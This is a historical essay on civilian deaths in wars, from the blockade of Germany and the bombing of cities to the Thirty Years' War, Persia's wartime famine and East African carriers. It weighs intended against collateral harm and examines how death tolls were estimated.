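Unlike a ban on explosives, a ban on all food puts pressure on a government only if somebody goes hungry. The German army had priority for food, so civilians were the first to go hungry. Their hunger had therefore become part of the method, which makes it intended harm, even if nobody in London wanted any particular number of deaths.

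Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of diseases related to hunger and malnutrition. In December 1918 the German health office published a figure of 762,796 and attributed all of these deaths to the blockade. The British official history also gave a figure of more than 750,000 (Cundy, 2015, *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919*).

Kramer doubts that the blockade was the main cause. Before the war Germany imported about a fifth of its calories, but 42 percent of its fat. Mobilisation took two-thirds of male farm workers, the army requisitioned horses, and the area under wheat fell by almost a third. The government capped food prices, so farmers hoarded their produce or sold it on the black market. Many of the lost imports had come from Russia and other countries now at war with Germany, which would have stopped selling to it even without a naval patrol. Kramer concludes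 that economic warfare as a whole explains at most half of the effect of outside causes, and that causes inside Germany probably mattered more. Russian cities also ran short of food, even though Russia had exported it before the war.

The German claim of 762,796 excess deaths also has a baseline problem, because it compares Germany at war with Germany at peace. Measuring the blockade's effect would require the death rate of a Germany at war but free to import, which is unknown. Kramer's argument reduces the number of deaths attributable to the blockade, perhaps by a great deal, but it does not change the policy's purpose.

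The Allies maintained the blockade after the armistice to prevent Germany from resuming the war. They let in relief food from March 1919 and ended the blockade in July, after Germany signed the peace treaty. Working-class families in the cities lived in famine conditions for many months, while the German army held one and a half million tons of food. The part of this hunger that the Allies caused is hard to call a side effect of fighting, because the fighting had stopped.

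### The famine in occupied Greece

Greece was neutral until Italy attacked it in October 1940. Germany invaded the following spring, and the Axis powers divided the country into occupation zones. Greek Reporter's *The Greek Famine During the Nazi Occupation* (2022) puts the death toll of the famine that followed at 200,000 to 300,000, with mortality highest in the winter of 1941 to 1942. That is close to 5 percent of the population, the share Kalyvas gives in a review of Violetta Hionidou's *Famine and Death in Occupied Greece, 1941–1944* (2006). By the definition used here, those who died were bystanders.

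Both sides contributed to the famine. The occupiers took food, and Britain, which had fought beside the Greeks, blockaded the country once the Axis held it. Hionidou's research corrects several common beliefs about the famine. Harvests did not collapse, and in some places they grew. Official requisitioning was less systematic than people had thought, and plundering by soldiers was mostly disorganised. Famine struck different places at different times throughout the occupation. Most victims died of starvation, whereas in many other famines epidemics caused much of the death toll.

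Britain blockaded occupied Greece to deny supplies to the Axis. It would have lost nothing if the Greeks had eaten well from food the occupiers could not seize, so the harm its blockade did was collateral. The occupying soldiers' plunder was also closer to collateral than to intended harm, since they wanted the food and gained nothing from the deaths. But both sides could see that Greeks were starving. Britain relaxed the blockade in 1942 under American pressure, and regular relief shipments followed. This does not seem to have hurt the Allied war effort, so it is hard to argue that the first winter's hunger was unavoidable.

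### The bombing of cities

At the start of the Second World War, all sides agreed that intentionally bombing civilians was illegal. According to Stephenson (2013), reviewing Richard Overy's *The Bombing War*, Britain gave up its restraint in spring 1940, when the fighting on the Western Front was going badly. It began attacking targets in Germany for a military purpose even where bombs would certainly hit civilians, though the harm to civilians was still collateral.

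In February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to make "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers, its main objective. The documentary commentary *Area bombing* observes that the British government would have considered such an instruction illegal before the war. The order was partly practical, because average crews could not reliably find anything smaller than a city at night. But an attack on morale fails if the population is unharmed and unafraid, so harm to civilians was now intended.

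Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that "dehousing" German workers was worthwhile in itself. *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of an official history published by the Government of Canada, describes early attempts to do this. In March 1942, 234 aircraft set out to burn Lübeck, a port with narrow streets and old timbered houses. Bomber Command claimed to have destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged another 1,976, over 90 percent of them residential. The raid killed 312 people and left 15,000 homeless. Four raids on Rostock destroyed 70 percent of its old town, but the aircraft factory there was back at full production within three days. British analysts already had evidence that the approach might not work, because German raids on Hull and Birmingham had caused no panic and reduced production by at most 5 percent.

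In *The Bombers and the Bombed*, Overy (2013) estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 people in Europe. Stephenson quotes national figures including 353,000 in Germany, 60,595 in Britain, 53,601 in France, about 51,000 in the Soviet Union and 307 in Denmark. In Hamburg, 18,474 people died on one night in July 1943. The Danish dead were bystanders, because Denmark had been neutral when Germany occupied it. France had declared war in 1939, so its dead were not bystanders, but "enemy civilians" is also a poor description of them, because most were killed by countries that were trying to free France.

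American aircraft killed over 300,000 Japanese civilians between March and August 1945, according to Snow's *Death from the Clouds*. The March fire raid on Tokyo killed some 85,000 residents, and the atomic bomb on Hiroshima killed about 119,000 civilians and 20,000 soldiers, according to Overy's *Rain of Ruin* (2025). American analysts defended such attacks on the ground that small urban workshops did much of Japan's war production. If destroying workshops was the only aim, the deaths in Tokyo were collateral harm. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the campaign, later wrote, "We knew we were going to kill a lot of women and kids". This shows that he foresaw the deaths, but does not by itself prove that he intended them. However, American leaders also wanted to shock Japan into surrendering, and an attack that hurt nobody would have done less to achieve that. President Truman told the public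 that Hiroshima was "purely a military base", although about six in seven of the dead were civilians.

### Genocide during a general war

The Ottoman government organised the killing of a million or more Armenians during the First World War, and Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews during the Second. The terms "bystander" and "enemy civilian" fit these people poorly. Ottoman Armenians were subjects of the state that killed them, and Germany murdered its own Jewish citizens along with those of countries it had conquered.

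The terms for harm fit much better. The organisers would have failed in their aim if the victims had all escaped unhurt, so the harm was plainly intended. Ottoman leaders gave a military reason, claiming that Armenians were helping the Russian enemy. Some Armenians fought on Russia's side, but that cannot explain why the government deported women and children from towns far from any front. The Holocaust did not help Germany fight either. In the spring and summer of 1944, with the Soviet army advancing, Germany used trains it badly needed to deport more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, nearly all of them to Auschwitz.

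The wars made killing on this scale much easier. About half a million Jews lived in Germany when Hitler took power in 1933, and many left before the war. Around half of the six million Jews killed were from Poland, and most of the rest were from other countries that Germany occupied or dominated. Germany could not have reached most of them without its conquests. War also gave governments censorship, closed borders, emergency powers and large numbers of armed men, and it weakened outside restraint. In May 1915 Britain, France and Russia warned Ottoman ministers that they would hold them personally responsible for the massacres of Armenians, but they were already fighting the Ottoman Empire and had little left to threaten it with. Hitler seems to have seen war as an opportunity. In October 1939 he signed an authorisation to kill disabled patients and backdated it to 1 September, the day Germany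 invaded Poland.

Mass killing did not always need a general war. Ottoman massacres killed many tens of thousands of Armenians in the 1890s, when there was none. War was also not enough to cause genocide, since governments fighting in the same war acted differently. Bulgaria, a German ally, handed over Jews from territory it had occupied in Greece and Yugoslavia but did not deport those living within its pre-war borders. The Ottoman and German leaders still had to decide to kill, although the wars gave them reach and cover and probably made them more radical.

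Most victims of the Holocaust would probably have lived had there been no war, so any count of excess deaths should include them. But their deaths should not be treated as a result of resisting Germany, because Germany killed most of them in places that the countries resisting it had failed to protect, and the killing ended when the coalition won.

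## Hunger and disease spread by armies that lived off the land

War could kill large numbers of civilians even when nobody intended it. In seventeenth-century Europe, transport was too poor for an army to bring much food from home, so it took most of what it needed from the people around it. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, tries to explain why this practice did so much harm to the population of Germany during the Thirty Years' War, when some other wars of the period did little.

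### What people died of

Outram started from a catalogue of epidemics, famines and other mass deaths in Germany that Gottfried Lammert published in 1890. He took every fourth page reference in its index of places, which gave him 348 reports for the war years. Plague was the cause in 224 of these (64 percent), hunger in 43 (12 percent) and military action in 9 (3 percent). The rest attributed deaths to typhus, dysentery, smallpox or unidentified causes.

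These are percentages of reports, not of deaths, so an outbreak that killed thirty villagers counts as much as one that killed thousands of townspeople. Lammert was mainly interested in epidemics and may have missed some famines. But when a report gave several causes, Outram put hunger first, which raises hunger's share. Neither problem seems large enough to change plague's rank as the most frequently reported cause.

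Battle killed relatively few people. The demographer Boris Urlanis estimated that nearly 200,000 soldiers died in combat and twice as many of disease. Some scholars had put battle deaths above two million, but they treated each army as if all its men fought one great battle every year, and they counted the wounded along with the dead. Outram concludes that battle deaths were at most about 5 percent of Germany's population loss. Wilson's later estimate of 1.8 million dead soldiers is three times Urlanis's total for combat and disease, so soldiers may have been a much larger share of the dead than Outram thought, even if few of them died in battle.

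Soldiers did not murder enough civilians to explain the losses either. Parish registers record 30 such killings at Landsberg in 1632 and 1633, 40 at Bayreuth and 7 at Weiden.

### From a tax demand to an epidemic

An army could destroy a community over several years, as happened in the village of Grandenborn in Hesse-Kassel. Count Tilly's soldiers, who fought on the imperial side, reached the area in 1623. At first they lived on regular deliveries of cash and food, under rules Tilly had negotiated with the local ruler. They plundered to some extent but did not kill people for their food.

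Armies on all sides used similar arrangements, known as contributions. A commander told a community what it owed, and local officials had to collect it under threat of burning or looting. *The Thirty Years' War and the Decline of Urban Germany* (Gierok, 2023) reports that Nuremberg paid the imperial general Wallenstein at least 440,000 guilders, and that Munich paid the Swedes 300,000 thalers in 1632 to escape a sack. Commanders generally preferred contributions to plunder because, as outsiders, they needed local officials to find money and lodgings. But the payments were ruinous, and wealth fell by an average of 34 percent in the 17 cities Gierok studied.

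In 1626 the system failed in Hesse-Kassel. The civil administration went bankrupt and the ruler abdicated. Tilly's soldiers killed four civilians, the first such killings on record there. The parish of Grandenborn buried 187 people that year, after burying no more than 25 in any year since 1598.

When deliveries stopped, hungry soldiers went looking for food themselves. A family that lost its grain might starve that winter, and if the soldiers also took its seed corn or plough animals, it had no harvest the next year. Villagers began to flee as soon as they heard that troops were coming, leaving fields unsown. A pastor near Darmstadt wrote that the land was so overgrown with firs that it looked like woods.

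Flight also increased the burden on those who stayed. Pert (2024) explains in *‘If you make the people run away, you will starve’* that armies set contributions for a whole settlement and left the inhabitants to divide the bill. Grandenborn had 82 households in 1618 and 15 in 1639, and the remaining villagers complained that they were still paying for everyone. If the demand had not changed, each household would have owed about five and a half times as much as in 1618. Villages that could not pay suffered more plunder, and more of their people fled.

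By the 1630s soldiers and peasants in many places hated each other. Peasants sometimes mutilated soldiers they caught, and soldiers burned villages in revenge. Plundering troops began killing animals and burning crops they could not carry away. The soldier Peter Hagendorf recorded that his army ruined the whole harvest around Colmar in 1635, cutting what it wanted and riding through or burning the rest.

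Most refugees went to the nearest walled town. Hans Heberle, a village shoemaker, fled to Ulm 28 times between 1631 and 1648. Refugees made up nearly 40 percent of Ulm's population in November 1634, and a few months later plague was so widespread that the council stopped funeral sermons for its victims. Strasbourg counted 9,812 adult refugees in January 1622, and about a fifth of its refugees died within months. By March 1636 the authorities thought 30,000 had crowded into the city, and they drove them out into a countryside that had no food. Refugees who got home could take plague with them, because infected fleas travelled in clothes and bedding.

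### Three explanations of the deaths

Outram compares three explanations of how the war killed civilians. In the first, the synergy model, hunger weakened people and disease then killed them. He rejects this explanation for most of the deaths. Plague killed well-fed people as readily as starving ones, and typhus seems to depend on cold and crowding, because body lice carry it. The evidence that hunger worsens infection is strongest for diarrhoeal diseases, which appear in only about 2 percent of the reports.

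In the hunger model, people simply starved. Outram considers this correct but incomplete, and eyewitness accounts support it. William Crowne, who travelled up the Rhine with an English ambassador in 1636, saw people at Mainz fight so hard over food from the ship that some fell into the river. But the size of the armies cannot explain the famine by itself. About 210,000 men were under arms at the end of the war, or 1.4 percent of a population of 15 million. Even with five camp followers per soldier (the highest ratio Outram cites), the total would be 1.26 million people, or 8.4 percent, and many of them were Germans who would have needed food anyway. Abandoned fields and destroyed crops help explain the famine.

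In the transmission model, troops and refugees spread disease faster and further than peacetime travellers would have. The epidemic of 1632 to 1639 broadly followed the main troop movements, from southern Germany to the Baltic coast. In a study of about 800 parish registers, all but 5 showed a serious rise in deaths. Earlier epidemics counted as severe if they killed 10 to 15 percent of a region's people, but losses now often approached or exceeded 40 percent.

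Outram's own explanation combines the hunger and transmission models through what he calls the socio-economic relations of warfare, the terms on which armies and civilians dealt with each other. Orderly taxation could have fed the troops, but violence made civilians flee, which cut the harvest and spread the plague.

Plague and famine might have come even without the armies. Milan, Verona and Venice had terrible epidemics between 1629 and 1631, and no army attacked any of them, although there was a war in the region. Germany also had bad harvests in the 1620s and again in 1635 and 1636. Bad weather is unlikely to explain all the hunger, since reports of hunger rose sharply before the 1635 harvest failed and continued after good harvests returned. The Italian epidemics are stronger evidence because they show that plague could be as deadly without an attacking army, but they don't show that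 it would have reached nearly every German parish.

### How much of Germany's loss the war caused

In 1940 the German historian Günther Franz drew on a very large number of local studies to put the loss at about 40 percent of the rural population and 33 percent in the cities. Critics pointed out that his sources usually counted households, not people, that some communities may have understated their numbers to avoid tax, and that he never explained how he derived national figures from local ones. Many writers in English therefore preferred 15 to 20 percent. Outram thinks these lower numbers were "apparently pulled out of thin air", because the critics had produced no new data. He adds that parish registers, which had nothing to do with tax, show losses of about the size Franz found.

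Estimates still differ. Pert attributes a figure of 15 to 20 percent to more recent scholarship, while Gierok calls 20 percent the most conservative estimate and says most are between 30 and 40 percent. The map in *Estimated Casualties during the Thirty Years' War* (Moss and Kroeker, 2025) still relies partly on Franz's data.

Franz's figures are population losses, not death tolls, and ordinary epidemics and famines would have caused part of the loss even in peacetime. Outram estimated that part with computer simulations of populations with different patterns of crisis. They suggest that between 1600 and 1650 a peaceful Germany might have seen anything from a 37 percent loss of population to a 3 percent gain, with a midpoint of a 17 percent loss.

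The table applies all these percentages to a population of 15 million. The last three columns show the loss due to the war, which is the total loss minus the peacetime change. A negative number would mean that Germany lost fewer people with the war than it would have in peace.

| Estimated loss | People lost | War's part if peace meant a 37% loss | War's part if peace meant a 17% loss | War's part if peace meant a 3% gain |
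|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.25 million | −3.3 million | −0.3 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 3 million | −2.55 million | 0.45 million | 3.45 million |
| 33% | 4.95 million | −0.6 million | 2.4 million | 5.4 million |
| 40% | 6 million | 0.45 million | 3.45 million | 6.45 million |

Outram's midpoint therefore supports his conclusion only if Franz was roughly right. If the total loss was 15 or 20 percent, the same baseline would mean the war was almost harmless, which is very hard to believe given what happened in places like Grandenborn.

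The most likely error is in the baseline, which covers fifty years, while the war lasted thirty. At a steady rate, a loss of 17 percent over fifty years is about 11 percent over thirty, or 1.6 million people. The war would then be responsible for a loss of roughly 0.7 million to 4.4 million. The pessimistic end of the range also assumes a severe crisis about once a decade, each lasting five years. Outram says that intense crises rarely struck a whole country at once, and by Gierok's figures Germany grew from 12 million people in 1500 to 16 million in 1600, despite repeated plagues. Growth had largely stopped before the war, but a peaceful Germany would probably have done better than Outram's midpoint. If so, the war caused most of the loss on any of the estimates, though the total loss could still be anything from about two million to six million.

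### Portugal and Spain

Napoleon's armies also lived off the land when they had to, and the same sequence of events occurred in central Portugal in 1810 and 1811, though this time the defenders started it. When Marshal Masséna invaded, the British, who commanded the allied forces, hoped to starve the French out. They ordered people to leave their towns and villages and to destroy crops, mills and anything else they could not carry.

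The historian Maria Antónia Lopes describes the results in Portugal in an interview with Diário de Notícias, *Nunca mais a população portuguesa voltou a sofrer tanto* (2021). French troops found the city of Coimbra empty and looted it for three days. They then stalled at the fortified Lines of Torres Vedras, north of Lisbon, and their officers organised large-scale plunder. Soldiers hunted down peasants to make them reveal hidden food. The violence was worst during the retreat of March 1811, when the French were desperate with hunger. Allied soldiers plundered too. A witness from Arganil said they took whatever the enemy had missed and were still dying of hunger.

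Lopes has counted 3,305 civilians killed by soldiers, almost 30 percent of them women, though the records are incomplete. A church official estimated in December 1811 that the epidemic that followed had killed at least 35,000 people in the diocese of Coimbra. If both figures are roughly right, disease killed more than ten times as many people as the soldiers did. Figueira da Foz, a coastal town that the invaders never reached, had no murders, but about 4,000 residents and refugees died there of disease.

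Most of these people were bystanders. The harm the British did them was collateral, because starving the French did not require Portuguese families to go hungry, but it was foreseeable that many would. Britain sent money, cloth and help with sowing, which were useful to the survivors but came after the epidemic.

*The Napoleonic Wars* (Prados de la Escosura and Santiago-Caballero, 2020) describes how the French planned to supply their army in Spain from home, but guerrilla attacks on supply lines forced them to requisition food locally. The British gave farmers bills promising payment for what they took, but farmers had to travel to Lisbon and wait for weeks to be paid, so many sold their bills at a large discount. Armies also seized livestock, which farmers needed for food, ploughing and transport, and forced mule drivers into their service, so less food reached the towns.

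The number of deaths is uncertain. Prados de la Escosura and Santiago-Caballero cite an estimate by the historian Canales of 600,000 excess deaths between 1809 and 1813. They suggest a total loss of nearly one million people, but this figure is plausible only if it includes the fall in births caused by a famine in 1803 to 1805, before the French invasion, so the 600,000 is the better measure of the war's toll. Soldiers made up only a ninth of the Spanish dead in Valdeorras, the one district for which they give a breakdown.

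A comparison of two cities fits Outram's argument. In Ávila, where resistance was moderate, deaths stayed near their pre-war level except during a second French occupation in 1812 and 1813. Albacete resisted, and troops sacked it several times. Deaths there rose by more than half in 1808 and 1809 and again from 1811 to 1813. Both cities had armies nearby, and the difference seems to come from how those armies treated them, though two cities are too few to prove much.

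### Typhus from Moscow to the Rhine

By Napoleon's time, plague had disappeared from western Europe and typhus was the main disease that armies spread. Typhus had also accompanied earlier wars. *Evidence of a Louse-Borne Outbreak Involving Typhus in Douai, 1710-1712* concerns a mass grave in a town that changed hands repeatedly during the War of the Spanish Succession.

The epidemic of 1812 to 1814 was much larger. *Farewell "Gift" of the Great Army* (Gladyshev, 2021) describes how Napoleon's retreating army left about 30,000 sick soldiers in Vilna (now Vilnius). They packed into hospitals, churches and private houses to escape the cold. Looters took their clothes and carried the infection home. Doctors recognized the symptoms and rightly recommended isolation and disinfection, but they blamed bad air and did not know that lice spread the disease.

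Survivors then carried typhus through Poland and Germany. In the spring of 1813, Bavarian officials kept many sick soldiers in separate hospitals, and few civilians caught the disease. Isolating the sick became impossible after the battle of Leipzig in October, when defeated French troops, prisoners and the pursuing allies filled the roads and soldiers slept in ordinary homes. Officials in Nassau, a state on the Rhine with about 270,000 people, recorded 9,007 civilian deaths from typhus in six months, or one person in thirty.

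Hamburg had the same experience as Strasbourg. Before the allies besieged it, the French commander expelled its poorest inhabitants to save food. More than 17,000 refugees arrived in neighbouring Altona, which had about 24,000 residents. They slept in stables, barns and crowded houses in midwinter, and over 1,100 of them died.

Gladyshev warns that all such counts are rough because the records often mix soldiers with townspeople and typhus with other fevers. Genetic evidence also leaves some doubt about the diagnosis. *Head lice as vectors of pathogenic microorganisms* reports that researchers tested 72 teeth from soldiers buried at Vilnius and found DNA from typhus in 4 and from trench fever, which lice also carry, in 10. Scientific American reports that scientists are only now identifying some of the diseases that killed Napoleon's men. The exact mixture may have mattered little to civilians,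 since typhus, trench fever and dysentery all spread easily when exhausted people crowd into dirty lodgings.

Armies that lived off the land still spread hunger and disease under Napoleon, but not in the same way everywhere. Portugal suffered the full pattern, including hunger, flight and epidemic. In much of Germany in 1813, disease reached people who had stayed at home, and even a well-supplied army would have endangered them if it carried lice.

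### Why armies needed peasants alive

An army that lived off the land needed the people who worked it. The French Marshal Villars warned his troops of this in the War of the Spanish Succession, and Pert's title comes from his warning. In 1621, after their suppliers had fled, soldiers near Speyer sent a remaining villager to tell the others to come home and prepare food or have their villages burned. In 1635, imperial troops in Lorraine had to abandon their cannon because they had eaten the draft animals.

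Peasants also supplied armies with labour and information. Robert Monro, a Scottish officer who served with the Swedes, had them dig fortifications, guard a pass, carry messages and tell him where the enemy was. Good maps were rare, so armies needed local guides, and a guide who hated the soldiers could easily mislead them.

The longer an army expected to stay, the more reason it had to leave civilians enough to live on. Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain, eats 60 and needs 20 for seed. An army that plans to remain can take the other 20 every year and leave the village able to feed itself. An army that is leaving next week can take all 100 because it won't need the next harvest. It may even prefer to leave nothing if the enemy's army will arrive next. In much of Germany, control changed too often for anyone to benefit from restraint. The Swedes took two years to set up a financial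 administration in the territory they occupied, then lost the battle of Nördlingen two years later and began to withdraw.

Some commanders wanted restraint but could not enforce it. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus issued rules against abusing civilians, yet by March 1631 one of his generals admitted that the troops were committing "unheard of excesses". Recruiters had promised mercenaries plunder, and soldiers punished for taking it might desert. Many soldiers also had no ties of language or kinship with the people they robbed. Outram contrasts the Thirty Years' War with the English Civil Wars of the same period, which used few mercenaries, involved fewer atrocities and had almost no effect on the total population. England was also richer and its wars were shorter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how soldiers behaved.

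An army's dependence on local food could also put civilians in danger from the opposing army, which could weaken its enemy by ruining the peasants who fed it. Gustavus tried to lay waste to Bavaria in 1632 for this reason, and the British order in Portugal applied the same reasoning to Britain's own allies.

Commanders had reason to protect farmers with ploughs and towns that paid on time, but much less reason to feed refugees who had lost everything. When strongholds in the Lower Palatinate ran short of food in 1622, they expelled "all superfluous people", residents as well as refugees. Ulm faced the same choice in 1635, when refugees who had helped prepare its defences were also eating its food. The merchants' guild argued that without peace the city might have to expel them, and that they would then starve or be caught by soldiers. This helped persuade the council to accept the emperor's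 peace terms, and the refugees were able to stay.

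## Neutrals and colonial subjects drawn into other states' wars

The clearest cases of bystanders are the people who died in countries that had tried to stay out of a war, or in colonies whose rulers entered one without asking them. Many of the peasants who died in Germany and Spain, by contrast, lived under rulers who had taken a side. Neutrality gave little protection to a country that lay in an army's way or owned something a great power did not want its enemy to have. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 even though the great powers had guaranteed Belgian neutrality.

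### Copenhagen, 1807

Denmark was neutral in the summer of 1807 and had a large navy. After Napoleon and Tsar Alexander made peace at Tilsit that July, the British government expected France to seize the Danish ships or force Denmark to use them against Britain. Britain demanded that the Danes hand over their fleet until the end of the war, but the crown prince refused.

British troops landed in August and surrounded Copenhagen while most of the Danish army was on the southern border, guarding against the French. In early September they bombarded the city with mortars and rockets for three nights, and the fires destroyed hundreds of houses and the Church of Our Lady. The city surrendered, and the British took most of the Danish fleet. Estimates of the civilian dead range from about 200 to about 2,000.

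The British bombarded the town so that the danger to its people would make the garrison surrender. They therefore intended the harm, although their goal was to get ships rather than to kill people.

Britain's fear had some basis, since Napoleon was already planning to press Denmark into the war. But Vattel argued for striking early against a stranger who levels a musket, and Denmark was more like a bystander whose musket the stranger might take. Nobody knows whether the Danes would have resisted France, because Britain's attack drove them into an alliance with Napoleon within weeks. Britain then blockaded Norway, which belonged to the Danish king and depended on imported grain, and many Norwegians went hungry.

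### Persia, 1914–1919

Persia, now Iran, declared strict neutrality on 1 November 1914. Russian troops had occupied its northern provinces since 1911. According to 1914-1918-online's *Persia/Iran* (2016), the prime minister asked Russia to withdraw them so that the Ottomans would have no pretext to invade. The Russian ambassador asked what guarantee there was that Ottoman troops would not take their place. The Ottomans did invade the west and north-west. British forces occupied parts of the south to protect the south-western oilfields and the refinery at Abadan, which came to supply up to two-thirds of the Royal Navy's fuel.

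Famine spread across Persia by early 1918. The occupiers were clearly responsible for some of its causes. British troops bought the entire grain store of the province of Sistan in 1915, and wheat there became scarce and very expensive. In Khorasan, Russian troops blocked the roads to all grain except their own army's. The British and Russian armies and the oil industry took mules and camels, and in many areas grain cost more to transport than to grow. Two of the main grain-growing areas were also battlefields between the Russians and the Ottomans.

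The occupying armies probably turned a series of bad harvests into a much larger disaster. A famine in one province is less deadly if merchants can bring in grain from another, but the armies had taken the animals and closed some of the roads. They did not cause the droughts that began in 1916, and the people who hoarded grain were Persian landowners and bakers. Persia was also vulnerable before the war. Encyclopaedia Iranica quotes a European observer from the start of the century who thought that hardly a year passed without a famine in some province.

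British officials disagreed with this, at least about their own troops. In a telegram of November 1917, in Qatar Digital Library's *File 179/1917 ‘Persia*, the British minister in Tehran regretted that an earlier message had seemed to blame the scarcity largely on Indian soldiers, and denied that they added to it appreciably. He also reported that 1,000 tons of flour promised from India had not yet left. The minister had an obvious interest in denying that the troops were to blame, and elsewhere in the file officials discuss the "valuable political effect" of relief work under British auspices.

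Most of this harm seems collateral, like the plunder in occupied Greece. But an account published by the Association for Iranian Studies argues that the Russians plundered farms and starved people partly to intimidate them, and that the plunder continued after the Bolshevik Revolution.

Disease caused many of the deaths. *Persia/Iran* describes outbreaks of cholera, plague, typhoid and typhus among soldiers, refugees and people looking for food. *Typhus Disease in Iran during the Qajar Period (1725 to 1925 AD)* suggests that typhus probably came from Russia with Polish migrants and Allied soldiers. Influenza arrived in 1918. One estimate puts its toll in Persia at 0.9 to 2.4 million, though other historians think this is much too high. The historian Ervand Abrahamian puts all deaths from hunger and disease at about 2 million and attributes most of them to epidemics. Influenza also killed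 people in countries that no army had entered, so the more of the deaths it caused, the fewer the occupation explains.

Most historians accept a death toll of about 2 million. Mohammad Gholi Majd has argued for 8 to 10 million, and *Historiography and Death Toll of World War I and World War II* (2024) raises this to at least 10 million. It estimates the population at 20 to 21 million in 1914 and at most 9 to 10 million in 1920, and counts the difference as deaths.

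The weak point is the 1914 population, because Persia held no national census until 1956. The same work gives a population of 12 million in 1900 and an earlier growth rate of 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, the population would have been about 17 million in 1914. Even 20 million would have required growth of 3.7 percent a year, close to Kenya's rate around 1980, when its population was among the fastest-growing in the world. Julian Bharier, who worked backwards from the 1956 census, put the 1914 population at 10.9 million. Subtracting the later population of 9 to 10 million from that leaves a loss of only 0.9 to 1.9 million. But Bharier made no allowance for the famine, so his 1914 figure is probably too low.

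The usual figure of 2 million deaths is also poorly supported. *Historiography and Death Toll of World War I and World War II* traces it to a 1922 book by James Balfour, a British financial official in Persia. Balfour was repeating the guess of a European resident who knew mainly the north-west and thought that 2 million of 7 million people had died. Balfour had separately found that about a quarter of the farming population of Tehran province had died. Other local reports are equally grim, including one from a north-western district where 106 of 240 villages had no inhabitants left, although some of the villagers may have fled. Two million deaths is more believable than ten million, but nobody has established it by counting.

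### The carriers of East Africa

Fighting began in East Africa in August 1914, when a British warship bombed the German wireless station at Dar es Salaam, and continued until after the armistice in Europe. Tsetse flies killed horses and oxen, and the few roads turned to mud in the rainy season, so the armies used people to carry their food and ammunition. Samson (2016) reports in *East and Central Africa* that carriers bore loads of up to sixty pounds, plus their own blankets and equipment.

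The system needed enormous numbers of people because carriers also had to eat. A man who set out with 60 pounds of grain and ate 2 pounds a day would deliver only 20 pounds to a front ten days away, because he would eat the other 40 on the way there and back. He would deliver nothing to a front fifteen days away. A longer supply line therefore needs many more carriers, unless they eat less. The Germans used about two carriers per soldier and the Allies up to six. Anne Samson and Melvin Page, writing on food in wartime Africa for 1914-1918-online, explain that the Germans stockpiled grain and moved it in relays, so that no carrier was more than a day's travel from home.

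Few carriers had much choice about serving. British East Africa, now Kenya, passed a law in 1915 that allowed officials to conscript men by quota, and in March 1917 it began conscripting as many men as possible. 1914-1918-online's *Carrier Corps* (2015) puts their pay at 5 rupees a month with food, rising to 6 after three months, compared with about 30 for a dock worker in Mombasa.

Disease and hunger killed far more carriers than combat did. In the Cameroon campaign, the official ration was 2,702 calories for a soldier and 1,741 for a carrier, and neither was enough. Carriers in East Africa often ate half-cooked maize and developed pellagra, a disease caused by vitamin deficiency. In October 1917 the British had fewer than 13,000 hospital beds for carriers, most of them too far from the front for a sick man to reach.

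### Counting the carriers again

For decades, historians repeated a figure of about 100,000 dead in British service in East Africa. It came mainly from Geoffrey Hodges, who published a breakdown by territory in 1978. In *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18* (2025), George Hay and John Burke, historians at the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, went back to the wartime records and found that Hodges had classed 42,476 men as "missing presumed dead" without explaining why. The Kenyan government source for that number had combined men reported dead, deserted or missing.

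Many of these men had probably gone home. Oscar Watkins, who directed military labour in East Africa, believed that most local deserters reached home. Army policy was to list missing carriers as deserters unless someone could prove otherwise. A count of confirmed deaths would therefore leave out men who had died alone on the road, but adding all the missing would include men who were back on their farms.

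Hay and Burke estimated deaths among the carriers who deserted or went missing by applying the death rate of the men whose fate was known. In British East Africa, the army recruited 179,189 men into its main carrier force, and 27,794 of them deserted or went missing. The army recorded 25,891 of the other 151,395 as dead, or 17.1 percent. Applying that rate to the deserted and missing gives 4,753 more deaths. Hay and Burke repeated this calculation for the other territories and added estimates for influenza and for units with incomplete records.

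| Group | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Carriers and other labourers, recorded | 50,930 |
| Soldiers, recorded | 5,125 |
| Deserted and missing, estimated | 19,312 |
| Unrecorded influenza deaths, estimated | 9,621 |
| Units with missing or incomplete death figures, estimated | 3,297 |
| **Total** | **88,285** |

The largest estimate depends on the assumption that men who vanished were as likely to die as men who stayed. The estimate could be too low, because a carrier who died unseen was more likely to be listed as missing. It could also be too high, because many deserters left close to home and so escaped months of dangerous work. In 1919 the acting governor of Kenya assumed that 14,000 of the colony's deserted and missing had died. Replacing 4,753 with that number would raise the total to about 97,500. Hay and Burke reject the governor's figure because he seems to have left known survivors out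 of his calculation, which exaggerates the death rate.

Their total is about 12 percent below the old figure of 100,000, so Hodges's mistake did not change the estimated scale of the losses much. The total covers only people taken into British service in East Africa, and leaves out those who served the Germans and carriers who died after their discharge. Samson gives 260,000 carriers for the Belgians and about 192,000 for the Germans.

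### African losses as a whole

Joe Lunn estimates in *War Losses (Africa)* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that the colonial powers mobilised about 2.35 million African soldiers and labourers in the First World War, and that about 255,000 of them died. About 157,000 of the dead were labourers and 98,000 were soldiers, many of them West and North Africans whom France sent to Europe. The soldiers are not bystanders as defined here, because they fought, though many had no more choice than the carriers.

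The total for labourers has errors in both directions. Hay and Burke point out that Lunn's British figures ultimately depend on Hodges, so they are probably too high. But the total leaves out labourers from the French colonies, for whom Lunn has no figure.

Lunn estimates that about 750,000 civilians died, including 365,500 in East Africa and 327,000 in West Africa. These numbers come from Vadim Erlichman, who projected how many people would have been alive without the war. That baseline is especially weak for Africa, because few colonies had a reliable census. Lunn calls the figures imprecise and offers them as a starting point for research.

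We know more about how these people died than how many died. In the Dodoma District of German East Africa, German troops seized nearly a tenth of the livestock and much of the millet. The British then took over the area and kept requisitioning. By December 1917 the local Wagogo people had supplied 35,000 tons of maize, and they were losing 4,300 cattle a month. So many men were away with the armies that families planted less and had fewer hunters to keep wild animals out of their gardens. When the rains failed, people boiled leather sandals for food. The historian Gregory Maddox, whom Samson and Page cite, calls this a "man-made famine", though drought clearly made it worse.

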